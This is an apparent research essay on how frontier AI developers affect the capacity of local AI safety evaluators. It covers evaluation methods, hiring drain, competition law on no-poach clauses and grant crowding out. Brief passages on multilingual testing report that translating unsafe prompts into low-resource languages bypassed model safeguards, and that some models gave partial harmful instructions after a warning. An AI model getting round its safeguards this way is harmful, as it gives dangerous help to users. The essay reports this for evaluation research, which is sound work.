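# How large AI developers affect the capacity of local safety evaluators, and partnership terms that preserve it

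## What local evaluators do and what crowding out means

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a particular harm. Developers test their own models, and other organisations carry out third-party evaluations. Some of these organisations are outside the United States, Britain and the other main centres of AI development. These local evaluators look at the languages, laws and risks of their own countries. For example, they might test how a chatbot answers a request for help with fraud in Kiswahili, or check whether a prediction system in an Argentine province uses sound data.

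A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When one starts working in a local evaluator's country, it may hire the evaluator's staff, pay for its projects, supply the models it tests or do the testing itself. A large foundation can do most of the same things. Any of this can strengthen or weaken a small organisation. Large companies also have more reason than before to look for outside evaluators. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

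The main concern is the local organisation's capacity, meaning its ability to choose, run, repeat and publish evaluations with its own staff, money, tools and model access.

### How an evaluation works

In the simplest evaluations, researchers give a system questions or scenarios and study its answers. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists the steps for third-party evaluators in order. The evaluator first decides what the evaluation is for, defines exactly what it will measure and picks tests that measure it. The evaluator then writes a protocol that fixes the test items, the wording of the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. After that, the evaluator tries out prompts and settings to find the best the model can do (called capability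 elicitation), writes the code, runs the test and checks for bugs.

The guide doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. This is a large omission for an evaluator in Lagos or Bogotá, because most safety research has focused on English and someone has to write the tests for other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes in the same network carried out these steps in a joint exercise. They chose five kinds of harm, including privacy violations, violent crime and jailbreaking (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). They translated 699 existing English prompts into nine other languages, some only in part, and native speakers checked the translations. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so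 the institutes didn't need a developer's permission. Singapore's institute ran the test in all ten languages. A third language model graded the answers, annotators at the institutes graded them again by hand, and the human grade was used where the two differed. For both models, the result in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, though these figures come from a single run per language.

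Each step requires paid work, computing power or both. People write prompts, run code and judge answers, and some of them have to know the local language and the place. The evaluator owns or rents the computing power, or receives it as a gift.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access to a model, where the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, from deeper kinds of access that expose the model's reasoning, internal activations or weights. It reports that most evaluators get only black-box access.

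All of these inputs are scarce in Africa. A Brookings essay on open models cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1% had graphics processors on site. Another 4% paid for them in the cloud, and most of them could afford no more than about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. The survey covers data scientists in general, so evaluators may be better or worse off. The essay's evidence on access is one interview with Sienka Dounia, a researcher with the Kenyan AI safety programme ILINA, who described meeting scepticism when requesting models.

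Evaluators close to the developers also run short of access, money and time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers say they often share a single access point with a usage cap, and the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp says an unpublished software flaw, one ingredient of a hard cybersecurity test, costs $50,000 to $100,000. SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves in December 2025, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

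### What a test in English misses

In the joint exercise, some answers in Kiswahili and Telugu opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. A team that tested only in English would miss these answers, and one that relied on machine grading might misjudge them, since Vij and colleagues found that such mixed responses still needed human graders.

A second failure can be mistaken for safety. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that many failed to help with dangerous requests only because their Hausa or Wolof, for example, was too poor to be useful. A crude scoring rule would count those responses as safe, but the protection would presumably disappear once the model's command of the language improved. It takes someone who reads the language to tell such a response from a refusal. Three people from each country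 also checked whether the study's test scenarios were plausible and culturally authentic, because existing tests tend to leave out things like local ethnic tensions and political grievances.

Models are not always less safe outside English, although early results pointed strongly that way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages (those with little digital text) raised the rate of bypassed safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer evidence is mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, including every Grok configuration. They found that failure to understand the prompts explained very little of Grok's result.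 But their main prompts were translated from English, so the result is weaker evidence about requests that arise from a local setting.

There is still a case for local testing. If a model's Swahili score can be higher or lower than its English score depending on the model family, the English score is a poor guide to the Swahili one.

### Who does the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised field probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete unaided, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues call all these figures approximate.

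The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, are all in the United States or Britain. They are Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that this concentration may reflect a lack of third-party evaluation elsewhere more than a lack of political support for it, but their only evidence is that a Shanghai laboratory's risk framework mentions outside auditing. Brundage works at AVERI, so he is writing about a group that his own organisation helped found.

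That census concentrates on organisations that test the most capable models, often with private access. Including people who test AI for their own countries adds more names, though few of them work only as evaluators.

Researchers at Kenya's government AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents in 2025. AfriGuard has many authors from Masakhane, an African research community for language technology, and one from the Equiano Institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the South African company Lelapa AI as an example of an organisation that both designs and runs its own tests.

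*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) has the best list of local evaluators in Latin America and India. GobLab, at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, has assessed more than a dozen models that public bodies use. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reverse-engineered a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in the province of Salta and found contaminated training data. Fundación Karisma in Colombia analysed a welfare classification algorithm from documents, without access to its data or code. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments that depended on the national identity system and broke down delays and rejections by caste.

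A frontier developer that opens an office in Nairobi wants to hire much the same people as Kenya's institute or Masakhane, those who can test language models in African languages. It has little obvious use for a team that audits wage payments, and could weaken that team only indirectly, by drawing away a shared funder's money or attention.

### Crowding out, absence and dependence

Crowding out is a comparison between two histories, only one of which happens. Let $L_1$ be local evaluation capacity at some date after the large partner has left, and $L_0$ the capacity that the same place would have had on that date if the partner had never come. The partner's effect is

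$$E = L_1 - L_0$$

A negative $E$ means the partner has crowded out local capacity, and a positive $E$ means it has crowded capacity in, for example by training people who stayed and kept testing. The measurement has to wait until the partner leaves, because until then its money and computers support everything local staff do.

An invented example shows how easily a loss can hide. The numbers are evaluations per year.

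| | Local team, if the partner comes | Partner's own tests | Total, if the partner comes | Local team, if the partner never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, before arrival | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3, partner present | 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Year 5, partner gone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In year 3 the country gets three times as much testing as it would have had alone. The local team is busier than before the partner came, and remains so after the partner leaves. Yet $E$ in year 5 is 3 − 5 = −2, perhaps because two engineers who would have built up the team took jobs with the developer and moved abroad. Neither the total amount of testing nor a before-and-after comparison of the local team would show this loss.

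The partnership may still have been worthwhile even if the figure is negative. Twelve evaluations in year 3 may have caught harms that four would have missed, which matters to the people those harms would have reached. The losses come later, or in work on questions that the partner had no interest in asking.

The number of evaluations is also a crude measure of capacity. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation needs freedom of method and interpretation, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and institutional continuity, and that an organisation can have one without the others. They also separate design authority (who decides what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, data, money and model access). A partnership might double a team's staff but take away its say over what to test, and a single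 combined score would hide that trade-off.

The main rival explanation for thin local capacity is that a country had no evaluators for an arriving developer to displace. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that this is usually the case. They count fewer than twenty published audits of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years, and say that "capacity follows funded demand", blaming a lack of anyone willing to require audits and pay for them. They write for Eticas, an auditing organisation that would gain from such demand, and their strict definition of an audit excludes language benchmarks like AfriGuard. Still, their argument is serious, and it means that a shortage of evaluators in a country where a developer is active cannot be assumed to be the developer's doing.

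Crowding out can still occur in a country that has no local evaluator when a developer arrives, because the definition depends on what would have existed later. A country with no evaluator in 2026 might have had one by 2029 if its two best potential founders had not taken other jobs.

An evaluator is dependent when it has capacity but could not continue if one partner withdrew money, access or computing power. Dependence can exist without any crowding out. If a developer's grant creates an evaluator where none would have arisen, and the evaluator closes when the grant ends, the country is back where it would have been without the grant, and $E$ is zero.

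Well-known evaluators also depend on developers to some extent. METR has disclosed, as NPR reported, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The AfriGuard team, Azime and colleagues, relied heavily on large companies but could probably have replaced any one of them with some loss of quality. They generated their scenarios with xAI's Grok 3, translated them with a Google service, and used one prompt wording instead of five on paid models to save money.

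### The state of the evidence

A search of preprints found no study that measures crowding out or crowding in for local AI evaluators, but one may exist elsewhere.

The closest work is by Adan and colleagues, who analysed documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. They can identify who designed a test and who ran it, but they have no comparison with what the same organisations would have done without their partners. They acknowledge that Kenya's role in the 2025 test does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated it alone.

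*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) says that questions such as how an evaluator's independence affects a market are hard to study because they are counterfactual and experimental data is not always available. It therefore uses a simulation in which six model providers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers interact over 40 rounds. It presents its results as hypotheses to test, not as predictions. The simulation has only one evaluator and no local ones, so it cannot show one evaluator displacing another.

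Researchers have studied the effects of large outside partners more closely in foreign aid, charity and foreign investment than in AI evaluation, so much of the argument about AI evaluators has to draw on work in those fields.

A direct study would need a list of local evaluators drawn up before any large partner arrives, covering places that later get one and places that do not. For each organisation, it would need yearly records of staff (and where leavers went), income by source, and the computing power and model access it had and who could withdraw them. It would also need to record how many evaluations the organisation designed, ran, repeated, published and had to withhold. Data collection would have to continue after the partner left. The simplest estimate subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the partnered group. If a comparison country followed the last column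 of the table above, the estimate would be (3 − 2) − (5 − 2) = −2, the right answer.

Real data would be harder to interpret. Developers probably pick partners that are already growing, which would make the partnership look more beneficial than it was. Organisations that narrowly missed a grant or a batch of free model access would make a fairer comparison group. A developer that recruits across borders also takes staff from the comparison group, which hides part of the loss. There are so few local evaluators that any statistical estimate would be very uncertain, and a handful of detailed case histories might be more informative. But Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so a researcher would need both sides to agree to open the records, preferably before the partnership began.

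## Hiring: how large employers draw staff from small evaluators

A frontier developer can weaken a local evaluator without ever signing a contract with it, simply by hiring the people who work there.

Few people have both the local knowledge and the technical skill to test a language model properly in Kiswahili or Telugu. Acquiring both takes years, so when a developer advertises five such jobs in Nairobi, the number of qualified people barely changes that year and their pay rises. A local evaluator with a payroll of $240,000 can employ four people at $60,000 each. If pay rises to $80,000, it can employ only three, even if the developer hires none of its staff.

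People who leave also take unwritten knowledge with them. An annotator who has graded thousands of answers can tell whether a model responding in bad Hausa is refusing or has failed to understand the question. A colleague remembers why the team threw out a test item, or which official is willing to talk about a welfare algorithm. In a team of four, often only one person knows each of these things, and a replacement with the same qualifications starts without that knowledge.

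A small evaluator that loses someone can train a replacement, but it may not recover the cost. Economists call training general if it is useful to many employers, and most of what an evaluator's staff learn about testing models is general. In the 1960s, Gary Becker argued that an employer in a competitive labour market cannot recover the cost of such training. Suppose a person's work is worth $v$ a year to any employer before training and $v + g$ afterwards, and the training costs $c$. After training, a rival will pay her up to $v + g$. The employer that trained her can match the offer and keep none of the gain, or let her go, and it loses $c$ either way. In Becker's account the trainee therefore pays for the training, usually by accepting low wages while she learns, which a graduate with no savings may be unable to do.

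Real labour markets are slower than this, so the employer usually recovers some of the cost of training. Suppose an evaluator spends $20,000 training an employee, who then does work worth $10,000 a year more than her salary. The evaluator breaks even after two years. If a developer hires her after one year, the evaluator is still $10,000 short.

### The Uganda experiment

The best evidence on what this kind of hiring does to a small service comes from health care. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) follows one of the world's largest aid organisations as it entered poor villages where the government had recently started its own health service. The government's health workers were part-time volunteers who visited homes with small children or pregnant women, gave advice and handed out basic medicines. The aid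 organisation recruited local people for almost the same job but let them sell household goods such as soap on their rounds, which earned them about $19 a month.

The study covered 127 villages. When it began, the government had a health worker in 73 of them and had failed to find or keep one in the other 54. The aid organisation picked 66 villages at random and entered them in June 2010, and a survey in December 2012 compared them with the rest. One of the researchers ran the random selection and the data collection as part of the organisation's internal evaluation.

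The organisation recruited someone in nearly every village it entered. Where the government already had a worker, the organisation hired that same person about half the time, so these villages gained about half a health worker each, on average. Yet the share of households that had received care from any health worker in the past year was 14 percentage points lower than it would have been without the organisation, roughly 45% instead of 59%.

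The researchers then split the villages by whom the organisation had hired. Each figure below is a change compared with similar villages the organisation did not enter.

| Village before the organisation came | Person hired | Households receiving any care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government worker | A new worker | +33 points | −84 |
| Government worker | That worker | −24 points | +64 |
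| Government worker | Someone else | +7 points (statistically uncertain) | −39 |

The top row rests on the random selection, so it is good evidence that the organisation's arrival saved lives where there had been no service. The other two rows are weaker evidence because the choice of whom to hire was not random. The organisation tended to hire the government's worker in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size, wealth and access to clinics, but still call this split descriptive. The infant-death figures also come from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

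The same person stayed in the same village and started to earn money, but care got worse, probably because her work changed. She earned commission for selling soap and nothing for health visits. In a separate survey of the organisation's workers in Uganda, free health services took up 21% to 37% of their time, or about three to five hours a week, compared with about ten hours for a government volunteer. The volunteers who applied for the new job were also more likely than the others to say that money mattered most in a job.

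The organisation affected schools as well. In villages that had no government health worker, the chance that the local school had opened at all in the previous week fell by 5 percentage points, from about 89%. Teachers were among the few educated people available, and the organisation had probably given some of them part-time work, though the study had no data on the teachers.

In *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, the later journal version, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025) attribute the difference between villages to the supply of skilled labour. The organisation often hired the government's worker where skilled people were scarce, and added a second worker where they were easier to find.

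This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI evaluation. A developer that opens an office in a city where fifty people can test models in the local language will probably add to the testing done there. If only three people can, and two of them work for the local evaluator, the developer will probably hire one of those two. The change in duties could carry over too. A researcher who moves from a Kenyan evaluator to a developer's Nairobi office may still test models in Kiswahili, but the developer will choose the tests and may want her to spend most of her time on its products.

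The comparison has limits. Volunteers are an extreme case because any wage is better than none, although Deserranno and colleagues argue that the direction of the effect requires only that the newcomer pays more. The aid organisation was also still in the villages at the time of the final survey, and it later expanded into all the others. The study therefore cannot show what would have remained if the organisation had left, which is the test for crowding out.

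### Hiring in emergencies

International employers can pay far more than local ones in countries at war or just out of it, according to figures Deserranno and colleagues collected from earlier work. In Afghanistan, a driver earned $40 a month from the government, $110 from a small local charity, $500 from a large international one and over $800 from the United Nations. For similar work, the UN paid about twice the government rate in Timor-Leste and about forty times in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The gap between local and foreign charities varies more. A financial assistant in Congo earned between $80 and $592 a month at local charities and $583 at an American one, so the best-paying local charities could compete.

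Ashraf Ghani, who was Afghanistan's finance minister before he became its president, complained that aid organisations had taken his best people within six months by offering at least forty times their salary. UN staff and the head of an Afghan charity have made similar complaints. This evidence consists of pay gaps and testimony, mostly about government employees, and includes no counts of people who moved. It makes it plausible that local charities lose staff in the same way.

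Some international charities have accepted that they cause such losses. In 2015, a group of them launched the Charter for Change, whose signatories commit to compensate a local organisation when they hire its humanitarian staff in the first six months of a crisis, or during a long-running one. The Charter's example is a fee of 10% of the first six months' salary.

### What is known about AI evaluators

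There are anecdotes about people leaving AI evaluators and government safety institutes for developers, but no one seems to have published a count. There also seems to be no published comparison of current pay that includes local evaluators.

Well-known people have moved both ways between large AI developers and evaluators. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. Three careers are too few to show the net flow in the United States and Britain, let alone in places like Nairobi or Santiago.

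The field is so small that even a little hiring would matter. Apollo Research has 15 to 20 staff, so three departures would remove 15% to 20% of its people. Developers' own safety teams also seem to be small. Olson (2026) suggested, from a rough estimate in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A developer that wanted to double its safety staff quickly would have few places to recruit from other than evaluators, universities and its rivals.

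*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on pay for people who write hard tests. It uses data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation tasks. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the rarest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more, while routine tasks paid almost no premium. These people are not safety evaluators, and the data come from one platform, but the pattern fits the idea that expert judgement is the scarce part of the work.

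The comparison with a "main job" also suggests that many of these people do the work on the side. A local evaluator can lose its best annotator for two days a week, much as the Ugandan schools seem to have lost some of their teachers' time. University laboratories and volunteer communities are especially exposed to this kind of loss, which would not show up in a count of resignations.

Developers have been hiring outside the main hubs for some time. Google opened an AI research centre in Accra in 2019, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in India in 2025. There seem to be no public figures on how many staff in these offices came from local evaluators, or how many would otherwise have emigrated. The second figure matters because a researcher who takes a developer's job in Accra instead of London can still teach, advise a local evaluator or later start one.

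### When outside demand enlarges the pool

Over several years, foreign demand can increase the number of qualified people by more than the number who leave. The discussion so far has treated that number as roughly fixed.

*Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) examines what happened in the Philippines when the United States made many more visas available to foreign nurses in 2000, then abruptly cut them back in 2007. Nurses in the United States earned about thirteen times as much as college-educated workers in the Philippines. Enrolment in Philippine nursing degrees rose from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006, although a former health secretary warned that the country would be "bled dry of nurses".

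The researchers compared provinces that had traditionally sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few, because other factors could have affected national totals. Nursing enrolment rose faster in the high-migration provinces after more visas became available and fell back after the number was cut, a pattern that is hard to attribute to an unrelated trend. In an average high-migration province, about 32 more nurses left each year and about 294 more gained a licence, or about nine new nurses for each additional one who emigrated.

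This gain had drawbacks. The researchers estimate that only 38% of the additional people who took the licensing exam passed, compared with 58% before the change. Most of the new nursing students had switched from other subjects, which may have caused shortages elsewhere. Many of the new nurses found nursing jobs in the Philippines, but others stayed unemployed or paid hospitals to take them on as volunteers.

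The result depended on two features of the Philippine case. First, colleges could expand, mostly because existing private institutions added nursing programmes. Enrolment hardly responded in provinces where a larger share of private colleges already taught nursing, which left less room to add courses. Theoharides warned in a World Bank blog post that the least developed countries might not be able to expand training this way. Second, American visas remained scarce. Hundreds of thousands of people trained for a few thousand places, so nearly all of them stayed.

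By contrast, no country licenses AI evaluators, so a university could start a course quickly if it had someone to teach it. But the people best able to teach it are the ones developers want to hire. Developers also face no visa quota, so if one needs eight people and a local course produces eight good ones, it can hire them all.

The number of jobs also matters. Students in the Philippines could see thousands of nurses leave for well-paid jobs every year. Five jobs at a developer's office in Bogotá are unlikely to change what many students choose to study, although an office of several hundred, or steady remote hiring across a region, might. Even then, the new graduates would arrive years after the first staff had left. Nursing training took four years, and a small evaluator could close in that time. Someone would also have to employ any graduates the developer did not hire, and the lack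 of paying customers for local audits is already a serious problem.

Foreign demand is therefore most likely to help in a country like India, which has many universities and a large technical workforce, and least likely to help a language community with only a handful of trained researchers. Researchers who leave for better jobs usually gain, whatever the effect on the evaluator they leave, and any assessment of terms meant to prevent such moves should take that gain into account.

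### Why employers can't simply agree not to hire

A local evaluator might ask a developer to promise not to recruit its staff, which competition lawyers call a no-poach agreement. In *Antitrust in Labour Markets*, a brief by European Commission staff, Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz (2024) distinguish no-hire agreements, which bar an employer from hiring the other's staff, from non-solicitation agreements, which only bar it from approaching them. They argue that both kinds hold down wages and keep people from jobs where they would be more productive. In their view, such agreements are usually restrictions "by object", whether they bind one employer or both. A regulator can condemn a restriction by object without proving that it caused harm.

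The natural defence is that an employer won't train people if a rival can hire them away. Aresu and colleagues call this argument "investment hold-up". They consider the benefits uncertain and think employers can generally protect their investment by less restrictive means.

The European Commission first punished a no-poach agreement in June 2025, in a case about food delivery. The German company Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in July 2018. According to the *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), their shareholder agreements contained clauses that in practice stopped each company from hiring the other's managers and key staff. In October 2018 the companies added an agreement not to approach any of each other's employees, apart from delivery riders. Both arrangements covered the whole European Economic Area and had no end date.

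The companies also exchanged sensitive commercial information and divided up national markets. Fortune (2025) reported that they admitted taking part in the cartel and settled. The fines came to €329 million, but the law firm O'Melveny points out that the Commission attributed no part of that sum to the no-poach agreement alone. The case establishes that such agreements are risky, but not how large a fine one would bring by itself.

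European law leaves a narrow exception for ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate contract needs in order to work and that go no further than necessary. *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny*, the law firm Hengeler Mueller's reading of the full decision, explains why the Delivery Hero clauses failed this test. They had no limit in time or territory, bound both sides in practice and did not apply equally to all investors. The broader agreement of October 2018 could not qualify because it had no legitimate contract to support it.

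An IT services agreement reviewed in Croatia is closer to an evaluation contract. The Croatian competition authority accepted its no-poach clause in 2018 because the clause was directly linked to the services and objectively necessary for them, according to Skadden's *European Commission Turns Focus to Competition in Labour Markets* (2024). Skadden adds that the Commission's 2024 brief suggests such arguments will rarely succeed.

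The EU's highest court has since left slightly more room for no-poach agreements. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Portuguese football clubs had agreed not to recruit players who ended their contracts because of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The no-poach of players agreement concluded by Portuguese football clubs* (2026) states that this agreement could be compatible with EU law, but leaves the outcome to the national court. As Garrigues, another law firm, explains, an agreement that isn't a restriction by object may escape the ban if it pursues a legitimate public interest by proportionate means. A local evaluator could argue that independent safety testing is such an interest, but it would be the first to try, and keeping football squads stable during a pandemic is very different from testing AI.

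A non-solicitation clause with a reasonable chance of being upheld in Europe would be part of a real evaluation contract and name the two or three people the test could not go ahead without. It would stop the developer from approaching them until the test was over, and perhaps for a few months afterwards, but leave them free to apply for a job on their own initiative. It would protect only the local evaluator. Hengeler Mueller's reading suggests that the parties would also have to show that organisations in their position would not have signed the main contract without the clause. A four-person evaluator could make that case, since losing one person might stop the test. Kenya, Chile and India have their own competition laws, so an evaluator there would need local legal advice.

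### Terms that leave people free to move

The less restrictive options let the person leave but change the timing or cost of the departure. None of them appears to have been studied among AI evaluators.

The least burdensome hiring term is a notice period. If a developer lets someone it has hired from a local evaluator start three months later, she can finish a test run, write down how she scored difficult answers and work alongside her successor. She won't be able to pass on everything she knows in three months, and there may be no successor. A very long notice period would also restrict her much as a no-hire clause does. Developers could also announce plans for a new office well in advance, so that local organisations have time to train deputies. In Uganda nobody had a central list of the government's health workers, so the aid organisation could not systematically avoid villages that had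 a government health worker. But there are few enough local evaluators that a developer could find them all before it advertised a job.

The Charter for Change proposes paying the organisation that loses the person, but its example of 10% of the first six months' pay would come to only $4,000 on a salary of $80,000. That is less than half of the $10,000 that the evaluator in the earlier example had yet to recover. A fee based on the unrecovered training cost would make more sense. It would start at $20,000, fall to $10,000 after a year and end after two, so it would not apply for the rest of someone's career.

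The fee could still hurt staff, because a developer that has to pay extra to hire from local evaluators may choose someone else or offer the evaluators' staff less. A high fee could therefore work like a no-hire agreement and raise the same legal questions. The fee is also of limited use to the evaluator where there is nobody else to hire. The evaluator can spend it on a recruiter or on training someone new, but the test it was running will still stop.

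Under a secondment, the local evaluator lends a staff member to the developer until an agreed date but remains her employer. The developer pays her salary and ideally the cost of a temporary replacement. She may come back knowing how the developer builds and tests its models, which few local evaluators could learn in any other way. But confidentiality terms may prevent her from using what she has learned, and she may still resign at the end and join the developer, since the return date binds only the two organisations. The arrangement works better if the evaluator can offer her a more senior job when she returns, with pay not far below the developer's.

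Paid training places are the only one of these terms that increases the number of people who can do the work. The Ugandan and Philippine studies both suggest that this number largely determines whether outside hiring does harm. A developer planning to hire four people in a city might pay to train eight, starting a year or two before the office opens. It needs to train many more people than it plans to hire because some will drop out, some will join other companies and, judging by the Philippine exam results, a rapid expansion will produce some weaker candidates. The developer would also have to pay for the trainers' time. If two senior people in an organisation of four spend half their week teaching, that takes a quarter of its working hours. Without extra money, the local evaluator would be cutting its own testing to supply the developer with staff.

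## Grants and credits: how one large funder changes a small organisation's income

A developer or a foundation can also pay a local evaluator directly. A grant of $300,000 may leave the evaluator much less than $300,000 better off, because some of its other income may disappear when the grant arrives. If $G$ is the grant and $c$ is the share of it that displaces other income, then

$$\text{net gain} = G \times (1 - c)$$

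If other income falls by $90,000, $c$ is 0.3 and the net gain is $210,000. A $c$ above 1 means the organisation ends up with less money than it had before the grant. A negative $c$ means the grant has attracted money from elsewhere.

Other donors may step back because they think the organisation no longer needs them. Economists call this classic crowding out. A donor who cares only that the work gets done has no reason to pay for it once someone else does. The organisation may also stop applying for other grants, because in a small evaluator the director usually writes the applications, and after a large grant she has a new project to run. A grant agreement can help keep the director applying, but it can do little to keep other donors interested.

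### Two studies of charities

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) separated these two causes using tax returns that 8,062 American charities filed between 1985 and 2002. Most provided social services, housing or food. On average, the charities received about $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in private donations, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

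Events such as hurricanes increase both grants and donations, so comparing the two directly doesn't show how grants affect donations. In the raw data, donations rose very slightly with government grants. To isolate the effect of grants, Andreoni and Payne used only the part of each charity's grants that they could predict from the seniority of its state's members of Congress, which affects federal funding but shouldn't affect donors' generosity. They estimated that an extra $1,000 in grants reduced donations by $757, so $c$ was about 0.76.

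Nearly all of the loss came from the charities cutting their own fundraising. For each $1,000 they received, they spent $141 less on fundraising, and each of those dollars would have brought in about $5.64, so they lost roughly $800. Donors gave about $41 more. The average charity was left with $243 of additional income, plus the $141 it had saved.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $295 and a 95% range of about $180 to $1,335. The central figure also depends on which charities the study counts. Leaving out crime and legal charities lowers it to $548, while adding environmental ones raises it to $1,262. Reduced fundraising still explains at least 72% of the loss in every version.

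Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found almost the opposite in Britain. They studied 5,071 applications for National Lottery grants, of which 61% succeeded. The median grant was about £139,000, paid over up to three years. They compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision. Because the lottery's committees may have favoured charities that were already doing well, they repeated the comparison using only close decisions. At many meetings, for instance, the committee had rejected an applicant that scored higher than one it funded.

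The successful charities' total income, including the grant, rose by just over 20% compared with the others. Charities with incomes below £1 million accounted for the gain, and larger ones showed no clear effect. Among charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by about £1.00 over five years, so $c$ was close to zero. For those with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, the figure was £1.64, but the data could not rule out a true figure of £1.

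Grants displaced some other income in the short run. Among medium-sized charities whose applications were narrowly accepted or rejected, each pound of grant added only 48p to income in the first three years, but the figure reached £1.11 by the fifth. That recovery depends heavily on one large and uncertain estimate for the last year. Andreoni and colleagues also found that grant winners were about 27% less likely to stop filing accounts, a sign of closure, after adjusting for the charities' characteristics, but they call this result only suggestive.

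The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. The American figure covers lost donations, and the British one covers total income, so a British charity that lost donations but won another grant would look unharmed. The lottery also paid mostly for new activities, so donors to the old work had less reason to withdraw, and the new work could attract its own funding once the lottery had covered its start-up costs.

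A charity's size probably matters as well. The average American charity in the study received about $1.7 million a year in grants and donations, and British charities with more than £1 million showed no clear gain either. But a £140,000 grant is hard to detect in a large charity's accounts, so the British evidence on large organisations is weak.

### Where evaluators get their money

A local evaluator with eight staff and an income of $500,000 is about the size of the British charities that gained most, and a first grant to test models in Amharic, for example, would resemble a lottery grant for a new activity. But the evaluator is likely to rely on a few foundations, and neither study concentrated on organisations like that. Andreoni and colleagues cite some evidence that other foundations give less after a charity wins a government grant, possibly because they already know the charity well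 and learn nothing new from the award. If an evaluator has three funders of equal size, one funder's decision to leave removes a third of its income. An average $c$ from thousands of charities is therefore a poor forecast of one evaluator's $c$, which may be zero one year and above 1 the next.

Replacement funders are also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development contexts totals $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in roughly a dozen institutions. Most of this pays for building and using AI systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no institution in this group that makes an independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

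African evaluators have relied mostly on project grants. Adan and colleagues found that such grants had paid for good individual evaluations, including those of Sunbird in Uganda and Lelapa AI in South Africa. But none of the cases they examined combined a permanent evaluation team, a multi-year mandate and dedicated computing power. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with a team and a mandate but no public record of dedicated computing power. A project ends when its report is published, so nobody has money to repeat the tests as the developer updates the model.

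Money for evaluators is concentrated in the United States and Britain too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and matched 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The developers ran 68% of the tests themselves, leaving about 166 run by others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funded an evaluator that tested its models.

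The ICML paper found that funding is more concentrated among a few funders than chance alone would produce in a small field. Its map includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and an evaluator in Bogotá that tests a welfare system would not appear in it. The map covers the best-known part of the field, which local evaluators might expect to be better funded and more varied than their own.

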